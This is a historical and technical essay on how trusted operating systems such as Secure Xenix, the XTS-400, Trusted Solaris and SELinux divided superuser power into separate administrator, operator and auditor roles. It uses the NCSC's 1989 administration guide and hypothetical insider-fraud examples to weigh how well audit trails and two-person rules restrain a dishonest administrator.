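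It is uncertain how much of this Secure Xenix had achieved by 1987. Luckenbaugh (2025), in *Government-Issue UNIX?*, wrote that he was the system's lead developer from January 1984 until 1989 and did much of its kernel work. He remembered adding fine-grained privileges only "near the very end of the project", and thought they went only into a variant for a separate set of requirements, the Defense Intelligence Agency's Compartmented Mode Workstation. The team took them from a reference implementation at MITRE, a research organization that worked for the government.

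If Luckenbaugh is right, the Secure Xenix of 1987 must have managed without a superuser in some other way. It could have divided the system among several special accounts and left a few trusted programs with broad powers, which would make it closer to LINUS IV than to modern Linux. But he was recalling events from almost forty years earlier and was unsure about the variant, whereas his own colleagues wrote the title of the 1987 paper at the time. The system may also have had a coarser set of privileges by then, which he would not call fine-grained.

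Nobody is likely to settle the question by running the system, because Luckenbaugh believes that all copies are lost. He threw out his own manuals when he moved. He also recalled that the government's evaluators asked for more material dozens of times, until IBM gave up and sold the system to Trusted Information Systems. That company's successor product, Trusted XENIX, later earned a B2 rating.

However the team divided root's power, someone still had to be able to repair the machine. A crash might damage the file that records which programs hold which privileges, and then no program could start with the privilege needed to fix it. Designers of such systems commonly provide a maintenance mode, in which ordinary users can't log in and one person at the keyboard has full control. On a PC/AT, anyone who could reach the machine could probably have bypassed the roles without using this mode, by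 starting a different operating system from a floppy disk.

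## 1989: the official guide and its six roles

The Orange Book didn't list which functions belonged to operators and which to administrators. The National Computer Security Center published such a list in 1989 in its guide NCSC-TG-015, whose primary author was Virgil Gligor of the University of Maryland. The title page is dated June 1989, the Center's director signed the foreword on 15 August, and the Center's 1992 guidelines on manuals date the guide to 18 October, so it probably reached most readers late in the year.

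Gligor wrote for manufacturers, the evaluators who rated their products, the officials who approved each installed system and the people who ran it. The preface reserves "shall" for requirements derived from the Orange Book and "should" for advice based on good practice. According to the preface, the advice does not supplement the criteria, which remained the only standard for evaluation, so a vendor could earn a B3 rating without following any of it.

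Some of the ideas in the 1989 guide were already several years old. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) describes an auditor as someone with administrative duties who selects the events to record, sets up the recording and analyses the results. The description is a quotation, which the reference list, in an edition credited to the US Department of Defense (1985), traces to a report on facility management and audit that Gligor wrote at Maryland in 1985. He worked on Secure Xenix, a likely model for the six roles, around the same time, so it is hard to know whether the auditor role began in the report or in that system.

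### Six roles

Gligor starts with three weaknesses in administration. Someone may change the hardware or software without authorization at any point in the system's life. Someone may break into an administrative role, usually because the login, the protection of the TCB or the separation between roles is weak. The rightful holder of a role may also misuse it, carelessly or on purpose.

He then gives three reasons to divide the work further than the Orange Book requires. The jobs need different skills and different degrees of trust, and no single person or role should hold every security function. Managers may have found the argument about skills the easiest to accept. As the National Computer Security Center pointed out in 1992, a programmer who maintains the TCB needs much more technical knowledge than someone who looks after accounts. A clear list of roles helps a site choose suitable people.

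| Role | Functions | Databases | Privileges | Required or recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Administrator | Registers users and sets their clearances; sets login and password rules; sets levels for devices and file systems; relabels files; answers alarms at B3 | User and system security profiles; map of security labels; file system hierarchy; system configuration | Works at several security levels, with some system privileges | Required: separation from operators (B2) and from non-security administration (B3). Recommended: separation from the Auditor and System Programmer |
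| Secure Operator | Starts and stops the system; mounts labeled disks and tapes; sets a device's level within fixed limits; finds damaged files; backs up TCB databases | Reads security profiles; copies TCB databases but should not alter their contents | Works at several levels, sometimes with system privileges | Required: separation from administrators (B2). Recommended: separation from the Operator |
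| Auditor | Chooses which events the system records; manages and analyses the audit trail; sets the delays that slow covert channels | Audit logs; lists of possible and selected events; audit reports | Runs programs with system privileges; has sole access to the audit databases | Required: separation from operators (B2). Recommended: a role of its own |
| Account Administrator | Bills users; collects usage statistics; enables and disables accounts on request | Accounting files; reads user registrations | May need no special privileges; can't change security profiles | Required: separation from security functions (B3) |
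| Operator | Backs up and restores users' disk volumes; measures performance; adjusts quotas; installs users' software | Performance and statistics files | Needs only some system privileges, but can work at any level from lowest to highest | Required: separation from administrators (B2). Recommended: separation from the Secure Operator |
| System Programmer | Installs, configures, patches and repairs the TCB; restores it after a crash | All TCB files and tables, including the Auditor's files | Has the privileges of every other role | Required: separation from operators (B2). Recommended: a role of its own |

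The National Computer Security Center counted just two required roles at B2 in 1992. Even on a B3 system, one account can hold the three most powerful roles (Security Administrator, Auditor and System Programmer) without breaking any requirement.

The Account Administrator and the Operator have the humblest roles, but their work can still expose sensitive information. Gligor classes the Account Administrator's work as non-security work but expects all its output to carry the highest security label, because a program could otherwise encode classified information in users' bills. The Operator makes complete copies of users' disk volumes, so anyone who has a backup tape has a copy of every file on the volume.

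### The case for a separate auditor

Suppose Hale, the administrator from the earlier example, is both Security Administrator and Auditor, and Ortiz has paid him to raise her clearance. An Auditor can turn recording on or off for a single user, so Hale can stop recording his own actions, change the clearance and start recording again. If he forgets to stop the recording, he can delete the log afterwards. The system should have recorded his use of the Auditor's commands, but that record would probably be in a log he controls.

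If a colleague, Mendes, has the Auditor's commands instead, Hale can still raise the clearance in a few seconds. But the system records the change in files he can't open, and he no longer decides what it records. To hide the change, he needs Mendes to help him, or at least not to look at the record.

Gligor justifies the role by arguing that, without the split, security in normal operation would depend on "a single, unaccountable individual or role". He presents the split as an application of least privilege and separation of privilege. However, his glossary gives separation of privilege an unusual meaning, which is keeping functions apart so that bad code in one cannot affect another. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term to mean requiring two keys for one act. Hale still needs only one key, so the arrangement is closer to separation of duty.

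Gligor calls such erasing of evidence "obviously undesirable", though he concedes that the Orange Book doesn't require the split. The National Computer Security Center's audit guide, published two years earlier, was less strict. It allowed the security administrator to take on the auditor's duties, and at C2 and B1 it allowed operators to perform every function, including auditing. The guide also lists "Auditing Administrators/Insider Threat" among unavoidable security risks.

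A separate Auditor role achieves little unless the computer protects the Auditor's files. Gligor proposes that only people who can assume the role may reach the audit databases, and only through the role's commands, whose use the system must record. Audit data also carries a label called System High, which dominates every other label. Gligor suggests placing it above all the levels used for ordinary data, so that no other user's clearance extends to it.

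The label has a gap, because the Security Administrator sets clearances. If Hale could raise his own clearance to System High, the label would no longer keep him out of the log. Gligor briefly mentions one possible solution: tying administrative programs to groups whose membership the Security Administrator can't change. If a vendor omitted such a mechanism, the auditor might not be independent in practice.

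Backups are another weak point because Gligor lets the Secure Operator back up the audit files if the Auditor doesn't, and the Security Administrator can act as Secure Operator. Hale might then learn what Mendes had on record, though he shouldn't be able to alter it.

Systems slow known covert channels by adding delays or random values. Gligor also gives the Auditor control of the delays, because they determine which channels remain fast enough that the Auditor must watch them. This power has little to do with checking colleagues, and it is the one area where the same person controls both a safeguard and the record of it. A dishonest Auditor could shorten the delay on a channel and stop recording its use, which would help an accomplice's hidden program leak data.

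How much Mendes could discover about Hale depends on how detailed each record is. The National Computer Security Center's audit guide is stricter than the criteria on this point. From C2 upward, it calls for a description of the changes that administrators make to security databases. Mendes might then read that Hale had raised Ortiz from Secret to Top Secret. To know that this was wrong, she would still need the security office's list of approvals. Gligor doesn't include comparing the records with that list among the Auditor's functions, so a site would have to arrange it itself.

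### Role dominance

Some of the six roles can take over others. Gligor calls this role dominance and warns against confusing it with dominance between security levels. One role dominates another if its holder can change the attributes of the other role's users and files and, if necessary, log in and act in that role. These attributes include a user's passwords, group memberships and permitted working hours, and a file's owner, permissions and security level.

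The relationships are as follows:

- The System Programmer dominates every other role.
- The Security Administrator dominates the Secure Operator, the Account Administrator and ordinary users. The same goes for the Analyst, an optional role for a user trusted to label imported data.
- The roles under the Security Administrator do not dominate one another.
- The Auditor stands apart from all these roles, and only the System Programmer dominates it.
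- People who share a role do not dominate each other, so that each remains individually accountable.

Gligor suggests using dominance to measure how much trust a role needs and how much harm can come through it. For example, a site might investigate a future System Programmer's background more thoroughly than an Operator's.

Dominance also shows which separations work in only one direction. The night operator can't raise a clearance, but Hale can set a new password for the operator's account, log in with it and mount a tape as the operator. The log would attribute the tape to the operator, but it would also show that Hale had changed the password shortly before, and an independent Auditor could connect the two. If Hale were also the Auditor, the operator might take the blame.

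The separation between the Security Administrator and the Auditor is meant to hold in both directions, so it is more demanding than the B2 division, which restrains only the operator. Gligor also allows a vendor to supply roles without a built-in hierarchy and let the site manage the relationships between them. A site could use this freedom to deny Hale the operator's commands, or carelessly give him every command.

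### The System Programmer

The System Programmer's databases are the TCB's own files and tables, including the programs that the other roles use. A System Programmer can change a clearance without the Security Administrator's permission by rewriting the program that checks for that permission. He can also rewrite the program that writes the log.

The log is also a weak check on the System Programmer because some of his work takes place before the system has loaded the Auditor's programs, when nothing is running that could record it. Gligor therefore says that the system must record all administrative functions "other than those used by System Programmers in maintenance mode". He acknowledges that a mistake or malicious act in this role could affect the security of the entire system and remain undetected.

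The System Programmer may work for the site or for the manufacturer, and Gligor makes no distinction between the two. At some sites the programmers can change the TCB's source code and rebuild it, commonly to add software for a new device. At others they can only install a finished version, which leaves much of the power to insert hidden code with the manufacturer's staff.

Among other remedies, Gligor recommends confining the System Programmer's functions to **maintenance mode**, when the machine isn't doing its normal work, wherever possible. This is the closest he comes to abolishing root, because no role is then all-powerful during everyday operation.

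Restricting this power to maintenance mode does not remove it, so much depends on who can put the machine into that mode. If one programmer can restart it alone at night, the restriction mainly gives colleagues a chance to notice that the system is down. Gligor wants the site to monitor this work by administrative procedure, meaning people and rules outside the computer. The National Computer Security Center later gave the example of independent staff physically auditing the installation of the TCB.

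Gligor's scheme also puts a small technical check on programmers, who may have to ask the Security Administrator for a special password to start certain repair programs, such as the one that mends damaged labels. But the Security Administrator, who manages these passwords, presumably knows them too and could start a repair program himself unless the system also checked his role.

The next remedy is to have programmers work on TCB code on a **separate development machine**, or at least on a computer cleared of users' data by changing the disk packs or overwriting the memory. This prevents a programmer from reading secrets while he tests a patch, but he could still put a back door in the patch and wait for the site to install it on the live machine.

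Gligor relies on configuration management, the practice of tracking and approving every change, to address that danger. Sites that rebuild the TCB should keep evidence for the official who approved the system, since any modification may invalidate its rating. The Security Administrator can also check that the TCB contains no extra privileged programs. These checks should catch a clumsy addition, but a hidden change to an approved program is harder to find. Gligor's references include Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which showed that a doctored compiler could insert a back door absent from the source code.

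Gligor also suggests that several System Programmers might check one another's actions. A second programmer can judge a patch better than an Auditor can, because he can read the code. This check depends on how carefully he reads it and whether he sees the version that is installed.

The last remedy is a **two-person rule**. A site can impose it as a procedure, or a vendor can build it into the login program, which then rejects a System Programmer's login unless another System Programmer is logging in too. With this rule, one stolen password is not enough to get in, and a dishonest programmer must find an accomplice or fool a colleague.

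The two-person rule applies only at login, and Gligor doesn't propose requiring both people for each later command. After logging in, the second programmer may leave, and the first may then install a patch that permanently removes the check. System Programmers are there to change the TCB, which includes the login program. The rule would be stronger if it applied to each sensitive command and if somebody outside the role controlled the code that enforced it.

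*Trusted AIX system management* describes a two-person rule on a later IBM system, where some duties require two of the three system managers to work together. The managers have different roles, so two people with different jobs would have to collude to misuse one of these duties.

All of Gligor's remedies are optional. He recommends the first two "whenever possible" and says that some environments may require the others. He also says that some sites need a form of auditing for System Programmers, possibly off-line. In 1987, the National Computer Security Center had listed write-once storage and forwarding audit data among its methods. A programmer who controlled only one machine could not alter a log stored on another machine or on a write-once disk. But if he had already altered the program that produces the records, the stored records would be false.

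### The design against a dishonest administrator

The guide's proposed protections are strongest against hostile code, which Gligor names as the main reason for separating operators from administrators. Administrators may run only trusted programs in their special roles, and need a separate account without those powers for ordinary work. For example, the Security Administrator changes clearances with a trusted editor. A tampered-with text editor in his ordinary account could not alter the file of clearances, because that account lacks the power to do so.

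Hale could still use the trusted editor to enter a false clearance. Gligor claims only "some protection against malicious administrators". He says that a role's privileges limit the damage a dishonest administrator can do, and that auditing gives some further protection. How much this helps depends on the administrator's role and aims.

The table below applies this test to each role, assuming a site has adopted all six and the separation works. The answers are inferred from the functions Gligor lists, because he reports no trials with dishonest administrators.

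| Role | Read secrets alone? | Change who may read them? | Hide the act from the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Administrator | Yes, for example by relabeling a file | Yes | No |
| Secure Operator | Probably, from labeled media and printed output | Only slightly, through device levels | No |
| Auditor | Partly, since the log may hold information from every level | Only indirectly, through covert-channel delays | Yes |
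| Account Administrator | Perhaps a little, from usage data | No | No |
| Operator | Yes, from copies of whole volumes | No | No, but the theft may look like a normal backup |
| System Programmer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Separation helps most in the middle column, because only two of the six roles can freely change the rules, and one of those two leaves a record that someone else controls. It helps much less in the first column. A spy could copy secrets without changing a clearance, and might need only an Operator's backup tape.

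Most administrators can see data at many levels, so Gligor says that a site must clear them to the highest level of data on the system and trust them to keep it secret. He also leaves administrative functions out of covert channel analysis, for two reasons. A site has screened the people in security roles, who are "therefore expected not to disclose information in an unauthorized way", and reviewers have examined the administrative code for Trojan horses.

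This division of labor was reasonable for the military. Searching for covert channels would be wasted effort against an administrator who can read a document on the screen and remember it. Other people were responsible for background investigations and guards, and Gligor states that personnel and physical security are outside the guide's scope. The guide therefore offers little protection against the most familiar kind of spy, a cleared employee who passes on what he is allowed to see. The roles protect the data that defines and enforces the policy, such as clearances and labels, better than they keep administrators from reading secrets.

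Evaluators also lacked proof that the roles would stay separate. Gligor recommends a formal model of the separation and suggests that existing data integrity models, including Clark and Wilson's, could guide it. He acknowledges, however, that no generally accepted formal model of trusted facility management existed. Evaluators could ask a vendor for a formal model of the rules about security levels, but for the roles they had to rely mostly on documents, code review and tests.

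### Twenty administrators or four programmers

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the benefit of giving fewer people complete power and requiring two of them to act together. Suppose a site has 20 administrators, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying it in a given year.

| Arrangement | Betrayal needed for complete control | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 administrators are all-powerful | Any one of 20 | About 2.0% |
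| Only 4 System Programmers are all-powerful | Any one of 4 | About 0.4% |
| The 4 System Programmers must act in pairs | Any two of 4 | About 0.0006% |

The chance that one administrator stays honest is 0.999, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.999²⁰, or about 0.980, and the chance that at least one is dishonest is 2.0%. With four administrators, it is 0.4%. Four people form six pairs, and the chance that both members of a particular pair are dishonest is one in a million, so the chance of at least one dishonest pair is about six in a million.

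Reducing the number of all-powerful people from 20 to 4 makes complete control by a traitor five times less likely. Requiring two of the four for complete control reduces the risk by a further factor of almost 700, but nearly all of that reduction comes from assuming that they act independently.

Colleagues often don't act independently. The four programmers probably have the same manager, and bad treatment or an announcement of layoffs could anger all of them in the same week. Friends may recruit each other. A foreign intelligence service that has found one willing programmer can ask which of the others has debts. A site may also have hired all four through the same background check, which could miss the same problems in each of them.

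One dishonest person can also do as much damage as two if the second person is careless. After a year of uneventful maintenance, a programmer may log in whenever a colleague asks and never look at the screen. He might even lend his password to avoid driving to work at night.

Suppose that once one programmer has turned malicious, there is a 10% chance that he can persuade or deceive another. The risk becomes 10% of 0.4%, or 0.04%. This is a tenth of the risk without a two-person rule, but about 67 times the risk with independent programmers. If the second login is only a formality, the risk goes back to 0.4%.

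Because the rule requires two programmers to be available whenever the machine breaks down, a manager may want to hire more of them. With eight programmers there are 28 possible pairs instead of six, and the chance of a dishonest pair, still assuming independence, rises from 0.0006% to about 0.003%.

The smaller figures apply only to complete control of the system. The chance that at least one of the 20 administrators is a traitor is still 2.0%. If ten of the 20 are Operators who can copy whole volumes, then they and the four System Programmers can all steal the site's files. The chance that at least one of these 14 people betrays the site is about 1.4%, and a two-person rule for System Programmers does not restrict the ten Operators.

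## 1990 to 2010: administrator roles in evaluated products

Buyers of rated systems in the 1990s could choose among UNIX-like products that treated administrators very differently. AT&T's System V/MLS, which added security labels to ordinary UNIX, was rated B1. Trusted XENIX, the successor to IBM's Secure Xenix, was rated B2. The XTS family of machines offered a UNIX-like environment at B3.

Only the B2 and B3 products had to divide their administrators' functions, so AT&T could let a single superuser manage the labels, backups and audit trail.

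The manufacturer of the XTS machines published a list of administrative commands and the authority each one needed, so the effects of the higher classes are documented in unusual detail for these machines.

### From SCOMP to the XTS-400

BAE Systems' *XTS-400 UK EAL5 Security Target* (2007) traces the XTS-400 line back to SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor. The National Computer Security Center evaluated SCOMP in 1984 and rated it A1, one class above the machines that followed. A1 adds nothing to B3's requirements for administrative roles, so the later machines had to meet the same role requirements despite their lower rating.

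The XTS-200's operating system, STOP, was developed from 1987 to 1989. The hardware used ring protection techniques from Multics, and the software gave users a UNIX-like environment. The XTS-300 moved to Intel processors. Route Fifty's *New Wang PC with secure OS earns NSA's B3 security rating* (1995) reported on its evaluation. Wang Federal was selling the line by then.

Work on software for the XTS-400 started in June 2000. The system could run most Linux programs without recompiling them, although its kernel was not Linux. By 2000, governments were replacing the Orange Book with the Common Criteria, an international standard. Under this standard, a vendor writes a *security target* describing what its product does, and a laboratory checks the product against it. The certificate gives an assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7, which reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product.

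sec-certs' *XTS-400(tm) / STOP(tm) 6.1.E* lists a certificate from March 2005 at EAL5 with additions. Version 6.4 received the same level in Britain, according to the UK IT Security Evaluation and Certification Scheme's *CRP242* (2008), and in the United States four months later. The line continued with BAE Systems' *STOP OS™ Version 7.3.1 Security Target* (2011).

### Roles as integrity levels

The XTS-400 had three roles: administrator, operator and ordinary user. BAE Systems separated them with *integrity levels*, which rate how trustworthy a program or piece of data is. Integrity levels are independent of security levels such as Secret. A public telephone list might have a low security level and a high integrity level, because anyone may read it but few people should change it.

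The rules come from a model that Kenneth Biba published in 1977, and they reverse the rules for secrets:

- a process may read a file only if the file's integrity is at least as high as its own;
- a process may write to a file only if the file's integrity is no higher than its own.

The machine had eight integrity levels and 16 categories that a site could combine with them. Untrusted software ran at level 3 or below. Ordinary users, operators and administrators worked at successively higher levels. Each user's record included the highest integrity level at which that person could work, so a site could make someone an operator by raising that limit.

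The system's configuration files had the administrator's integrity level, so an operator's programs couldn't write to them, even if the operator owned and had written those programs. Where operators needed to change some of this data, BAE Systems supplied trusted commands with special privileges to make those changes.

The first of Biba's rules also protected administrators from hostile code, because STOP treated running a program as reading it. If Hale, the administrator in the earlier examples, was working at administrator integrity, he couldn't start a doctored text editor with a low integrity level. The command for running untrusted programs also did not work above level 3. He had to drop to an ordinary user's level to run a game or a colleague's program, which then ran without his administrative powers.

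This is close to the B3 requirement to limit non-security functions in the security administrator's role. An administrator could get around it by raising the program's integrity label. A colleague might persuade Hale to do so.

### The commands reserved to each role

BAE Systems listed the minimum integrity level for each trusted command. The main differences between operators and administrators were as follows.

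| Task | Operator | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down or restart the machine | With a separate permission | With a separate permission |
| Mount, check and repair file systems | Yes | Yes |
| Save files to tape and restore them | Yes, within limits set by levels | Yes, within limits set by levels |
| Start the printing system | Yes | Yes |
| List the audit files and start a new one | Yes | Yes |
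| Read, search or delete audit files | No | Yes |
| Choose which events the system records | No | Yes |
| Create users and set their clearances and roles | No | Yes |
| Set the rules for passwords and lockouts | No | Yes |
| Configure devices and networks | No | Yes |
| Install system software and give programs privileges | No | Yes |

The XTS-400's restore command, unlike a typical UNIX restore program, would not overwrite an existing file whose integrity level was higher than the user's. An operator could therefore recover an analyst's lost report but could not use a tape he had prepared to replace the administrator's configuration files.

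Saving files was less restricted. An operator had to be working at or above the security level of every file he saved, but BAE Systems didn't list the owner's permission among the conditions, so an operator with a Top Secret clearance could probably copy Top Secret files that their owners hadn't allowed him to open. He also had to attach a paper label to the tape himself, so the label's accuracy depended on his honesty and care.

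The security target is inconsistent about who could set the clock. Its requirements allow only administrators to change the system time, but a later passage describes an interface that lets an operator change it. The audit records took their times from that clock, so an operator who could change it might make his midnight backup look like part of the day shift's work, although the system could also record changes to the time.

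### Three roles instead of six

The XTS-400's administrator did the work of two of the six roles in the 1989 guide, the Security Administrator and the Auditor, and also managed accounts, which had been part of the Account Administrator's job. The administrator set the delay that slowed covert channels, a task the guide had given to the Auditor. The XTS-400's operator did most of the work of the guide's two operator roles.

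Administrators also had some of the System Programmer's power. They could install system software and decide which programs had special privileges. Neither task required the source code, and the manufacturer supplied changes to the operating system itself.

BAE Systems said the product "may provide multiple administrator roles", such as an audit administrator, but the same document lists only one. The company therefore built what B3 required without adopting the guide's main recommendation.

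A site could still have partly divided administrators by giving them different security clearances. The commands for configuring devices and networks required the highest integrity level but the lowest security level, while those for editing users and reading the audit trail required the highest level of both. A network administrator with a high integrity limit and no access to secrets could therefore have configured networks but not changed clearances or read the audit trail.

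The same method could not produce an independent auditor, because reading the audit trail required the same combination of levels as changing a clearance. The system had separate permissions for certain actions, such as shutting the machine down, but BAE Systems listed none that would have let a site give someone access to the audit trail but not to the user database.

### Logging in through the trusted path

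Every user had to press the *secure attention key* before logging in to an XTS-400. The key was Ctrl-Alt-SysRq on the main console and Break on other terminals. The TCB then opened a trusted path and displayed its own prompt.

The same key gave access to administrative commands. If Hale pressed it while logged in, the system disconnected his running programs from the screen and keyboard and let him type a trusted command. He could reconnect the programs afterwards.

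BAE Systems also required that no signal from the computer could make the terminal send a Break or stop the user from sending one. Otherwise a hostile program might have triggered a Break itself or disabled the key.

*Validation Report BAE Systems Information Technology, Inc. XTS-400 Version 6.4.U4* (2008), from the National Information Assurance Partnership, the American body that oversees Common Criteria evaluations, adds that users couldn't run trusted commands from the graphical desktop, which the system suspended whenever somebody opened the trusted path. The system also didn't support network logins. Administrators had to use the console or a directly connected terminal, which was inconvenient, but someone who stole an administrator's password would also have needed to get into the building to use it.

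A user had to request administrator powers explicitly, and the system could record the request. A process could not raise its own integrity level, but it could start another process at a higher level within the user's clearance. Users could also choose their default login level. To avoid switching, an administrator could presumably have made the highest level his default, which would have given him his full powers at every login.

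### Changing a clearance and deleting the record

Suppose Ortiz has paid Hale, who works on an XTS-400, to raise her clearance from Secret to Top Secret. Hale presses the secure attention key, moves to the highest security and integrity levels, and runs the command that edits user records.

The audit requirements were stricter than the Orange Book's. When somebody changed the system's security data, the record had to include the old and new values, so an investigator could have seen that Ortiz's clearance went from Secret to Top Secret, and the record would also have identified Hale.

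But Hale could delete the file that contained the record without starting a new session, because the command for removing audit files worked at the same levels as the command for editing users.

BAE Systems also protected the audit files with *subtypes*, which allowed only certain programs to open certain kinds of file. The audit command could display or delete an audit file but had no option for editing one. Hale could therefore delete a whole file, but he couldn't remove only the line about Ortiz.

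Operators could list the audit files but not read them. An operator who copied the list into a notebook at the end of each shift could have noticed when a file disappeared. This would have taken almost no effort, but the site would have had to adopt the practice itself, since BAE Systems assumed only that administrators would review the logs regularly. The operator would also have needed the highest security clearance to run the command that listed the files.

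Hale might try to avoid creating an audit record. Administrators could exclude events from the audit trail by type or by user, so he could exclude himself, but the system could record changes to the audit settings. If he turned auditing off, the change might not take effect until the machine restarted, and his colleagues would probably notice a restart on a busy machine.

The alarms would not have helped, because BAE Systems specified only one rule for detecting possible violations. The rule was to watch for repeated failed logins, and Hale would not have triggered it because he knows his password.

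### Privileged programs and guards

Administrators also controlled which programs could break STOP's access rules. STOP divided that right into 15 privileges, most of them narrow. One let a program read files above its security level, and another let it write to files below that level. Others let it ignore the permissions set by a file's owner or change a file's labels. An administrator attached privileges to a program file, and the program had only those privileges no matter who ran it.

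For each privilege, the manufacturer's testers checked that a program with the privilege could perform the matching action. They then gave a program every privilege except that one and checked that the action failed. The second check is a good test of separation because it would have exposed a privilege that also granted the powers of another, as some Linux privileges do.

The test couldn't show whether an administrator would assign privileges to programs wisely. With a single program that could ignore both the security rules and the subtypes, Hale could still have rewritten the audit trail. The National Information Assurance Partnership warned that adding a privileged program took the machine out of its evaluated configuration, and the same warning appeared in the manuals.

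The Partnership notes that people often used the XTS as a *guard*, a machine between two networks of different sensitivity that checks each message and passes on only what the rules allow. A guard that moves an approved message from a Top Secret network to a Secret one may need the privilege to write to a lower level. BAE Systems sold guard software, but the evaluation didn't cover it, and installing it could invalidate the system's rating.

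Whoever maintained the guard's rules could be as dangerous as an administrator. An administrator who added a rule passing every message from one colleague's account could have let secrets out through the guard without changing anyone's clearance. The evaluation of the administrator and operator roles did not examine such rules because they were part of the application.

### Roles under the Common Criteria

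The Orange Book tied its role requirements to its classes, so every B3 product had to have a security administrator role. The Common Criteria specifies security functions separately from assurance. A product can reach EAL5 with many roles or very few, because the level describes how carefully the laboratory examined the vendor's claims.

Three of its requirements concern roles directly:

| Requirement | Effect | Did the XTS-400 target include it? |
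|---|---|---|
| FMT_SMR.1 | The system maintains a list of roles, which the author of the target fills in, and can associate users with them | Yes |
| FMT_SMR.2 | The system also enforces conditions on roles, for example that nobody may be both auditor and administrator | No |
| FMT_SMR.3 | A user must make an explicit request to assume certain roles | Yes |

Customers often rely on a *protection profile*, a standard set of requirements for one kind of product. The XTS-400 conformed to the Labeled Security Protection Profile of 1999, which corresponds roughly to B1. The profile required only FMT_SMR.1, but BAE Systems chose to add the explicit request, the nearest equivalent to B3's "distinct auditable action".

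Customers may not have cared much about separate administrator roles. The company wrote that its customers wanted the additional functions, but it separately listed three functions that existing customers required, and none concerned roles. The three were detecting possible violations, rejecting insecure settings and running self-tests.

Without FMT_SMR.2, the system didn't have to prevent one person from holding several roles. BAE Systems assumed that a site would have procedures for appointing "one or more operators and administrators". A site with one person in both jobs would have satisfied that assumption.

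The British and American evaluations differed on how far to trust administrators. The security target for the British version lists among the threats a hostile administrator with high resources and high motivation. BAE Systems claimed that the audit trail and limits on the role would mitigate the threat. The American report on a closely related version instead assumes that administrators "are trusted not to abuse their authority".

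The American assumption fits the design better. With one administrative role, the audit trail could restrain an administrator only if there were at least two administrators and neither deleted the audit files before the other looked at them. The role was not supposed to give administrators automatic access to users' files, but the trusted file command let an administrator read a file without the owner's permission if he was working at a sufficient security level and could open that kind of file.

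The laboratory ran all the manufacturer's functional tests and added some of its own. The National Security Agency then attacked the system and found several flaws in version 6.4.U3. BAE Systems had to correct them, and the Agency concluded that the corrected version resisted attackers of moderate ability. The findings, however, contain only a few sentences on the separation of operators and administrators, much like the 1986 Multics evaluation, and the evaluation excluded dishonest administrators by assumption.

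### Privilege sets in ordinary UNIX and Linux

Few organizations bought an XTS, and most administrators worked on general-purpose UNIX systems. From the early 1990s, vendors tried to give these systems the same kind of divided privileges. A version of UNIX System V Release 4 with enhanced security attached two sets of privileges to a program file. The program always received its *fixed* privileges, but it received its *inheritable* privileges only if the process that started it already had them.

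Inheritable privileges allow a system to have roles without a superuser. If a backup program had a fixed privilege to read all files, the system would need some other way to stop ordinary users from running it. With an inheritable privilege, the program can read all files when an operator runs it, because the operator's login supplies the privilege, but it gets no special access when anyone else runs it.

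Linux adopted a similar scheme and has been able to attach privileges, which it calls *capabilities*, to program files since 2008. In the form that applied during those years, the rule for a newly started program was:

new permitted set = (process's inheritable set ∩ file's inheritable set) ∪ (file's permitted set ∩ bounding set)

The symbol ∩ means what two sets have in common, and ∪ means the two sets combined. The bounding set is an upper limit the system can place on a process and everything it starts.

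Suppose Petrov's login gives him one inheritable capability, the power to read any file regardless of its permissions. The backup program has the same capability in its inheritable set and nothing in its permitted set. When Petrov starts the program, the first bracket yields that capability, so the program can read every file. His text editor's file has no capabilities, so both brackets are empty and the editor can read only what Petrov may read. If Ortiz starts the backup program, she gets no special access, because her process has no inheritable capabilities.

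The rule has little effect if the system still has root. By default, Linux treats any program started by user 0 as though its file carried every capability. It does much the same for *set-user-ID* programs owned by root, which run with root's powers no matter who starts them. An administrator can turn this behavior off, but few do, because many programs depend on it.

A site that wanted to remove those programs had to work out which privileges each one used. Some programs needed a privilege only in rare circumstances, so a mistake might stay hidden until a disk failed or a network connection dropped. Others contained their own check for user 0 and would not run as any other user, even with every privilege they needed.

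Maintenance caused further trouble because the privileges are stored alongside the file. An old backup tool that saved only the contents and the usual permission bits would restore a program without its privileges, and the program would then fail for no visible reason. An administrator in a hurry would be tempted to restore the program's root powers with one familiar command and postpone the proper repair.

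### Defaults in Solaris and SELinux

Two general-purpose systems, Sun's Trusted Solaris and later the Trusted Extensions to Solaris 10, came closer to the guide's scheme than the XTS-400 did. They required two roles to set up a user. The System Administrator created the account, and the Security Administrator then set its security attributes, such as its password and the labels at which the user could work.

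This arrangement separates duties in the bookkeeper's sense, because neither role alone can give a fictitious employee an account with a clearance. If Hale is only a System Administrator, he can create the account but can't give it a clearance. A Security Administrator can set the clearance, but only after someone else creates the account. The arrangement doesn't prevent the fraud with Ortiz, because she already has an account and a dishonest Security Administrator can change her clearance without help.

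SELinux, a set of mandatory controls for Linux that the National Security Agency released in 2000, went further for sites that needed security labels. Its policy for such sites has three administrative roles:

- the system administrator runs the machine;
- the security administrator manages the security policy and the labels;
- the audit administrator manages the audit trail.

The audit role matches the guide's main recommendation. The controls apply even to processes with user ID 0, so a system administrator logged in as root can be barred from reading the audit log.

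The defaults weakened this division. Most Linux distributions with SELinux use the *targeted* policy, which confines network services but leaves an administrator who logs in as root almost unrestricted. The three roles matter only if a site installs the stricter policy. Even then, the standard policy lets the root identity take on all three roles, and anyone with root's password can switch between them by entering it again. Red Hat's version of the strict policy later included a module that gives the system administrator the security administrator's rights by default, and sites must disable it to keep the roles separate.

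Merging the roles by default is understandable, because a distributor can't know whether a customer has three administrators, and customers will complain if a system locks out its only one. But this default also lets a site pass a software inspection because its software supports three roles, even though one person uses all of them.

### One person in every role

Giving one person all three roles seems to defeat the purpose of separating them. If Hale holds all three, he can cover his tracks as easily as he could with root, though he has to type a few more commands. A manager who reads about the three roles in a brochure may also be overconfident.

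But administrator roles also protect against dangers that don't involve a dishonest employee, and the XTS-400 shows how much of that protection remains when one person holds all the roles. The comparison below is inferred from the XTS-400's design.

| Danger | Different people hold the roles | One person holds every role | Everyone uses one root account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile code in a program used for everyday work | Can't change the system's security settings | Can't change the system's security settings | Can change anything |
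| A mistyped command | Damage limited by the current role | Damage limited by the current role | Damage has no limit |
| A stolen password | The thief gets one person's role | The thief gets every role | The thief gets everything |
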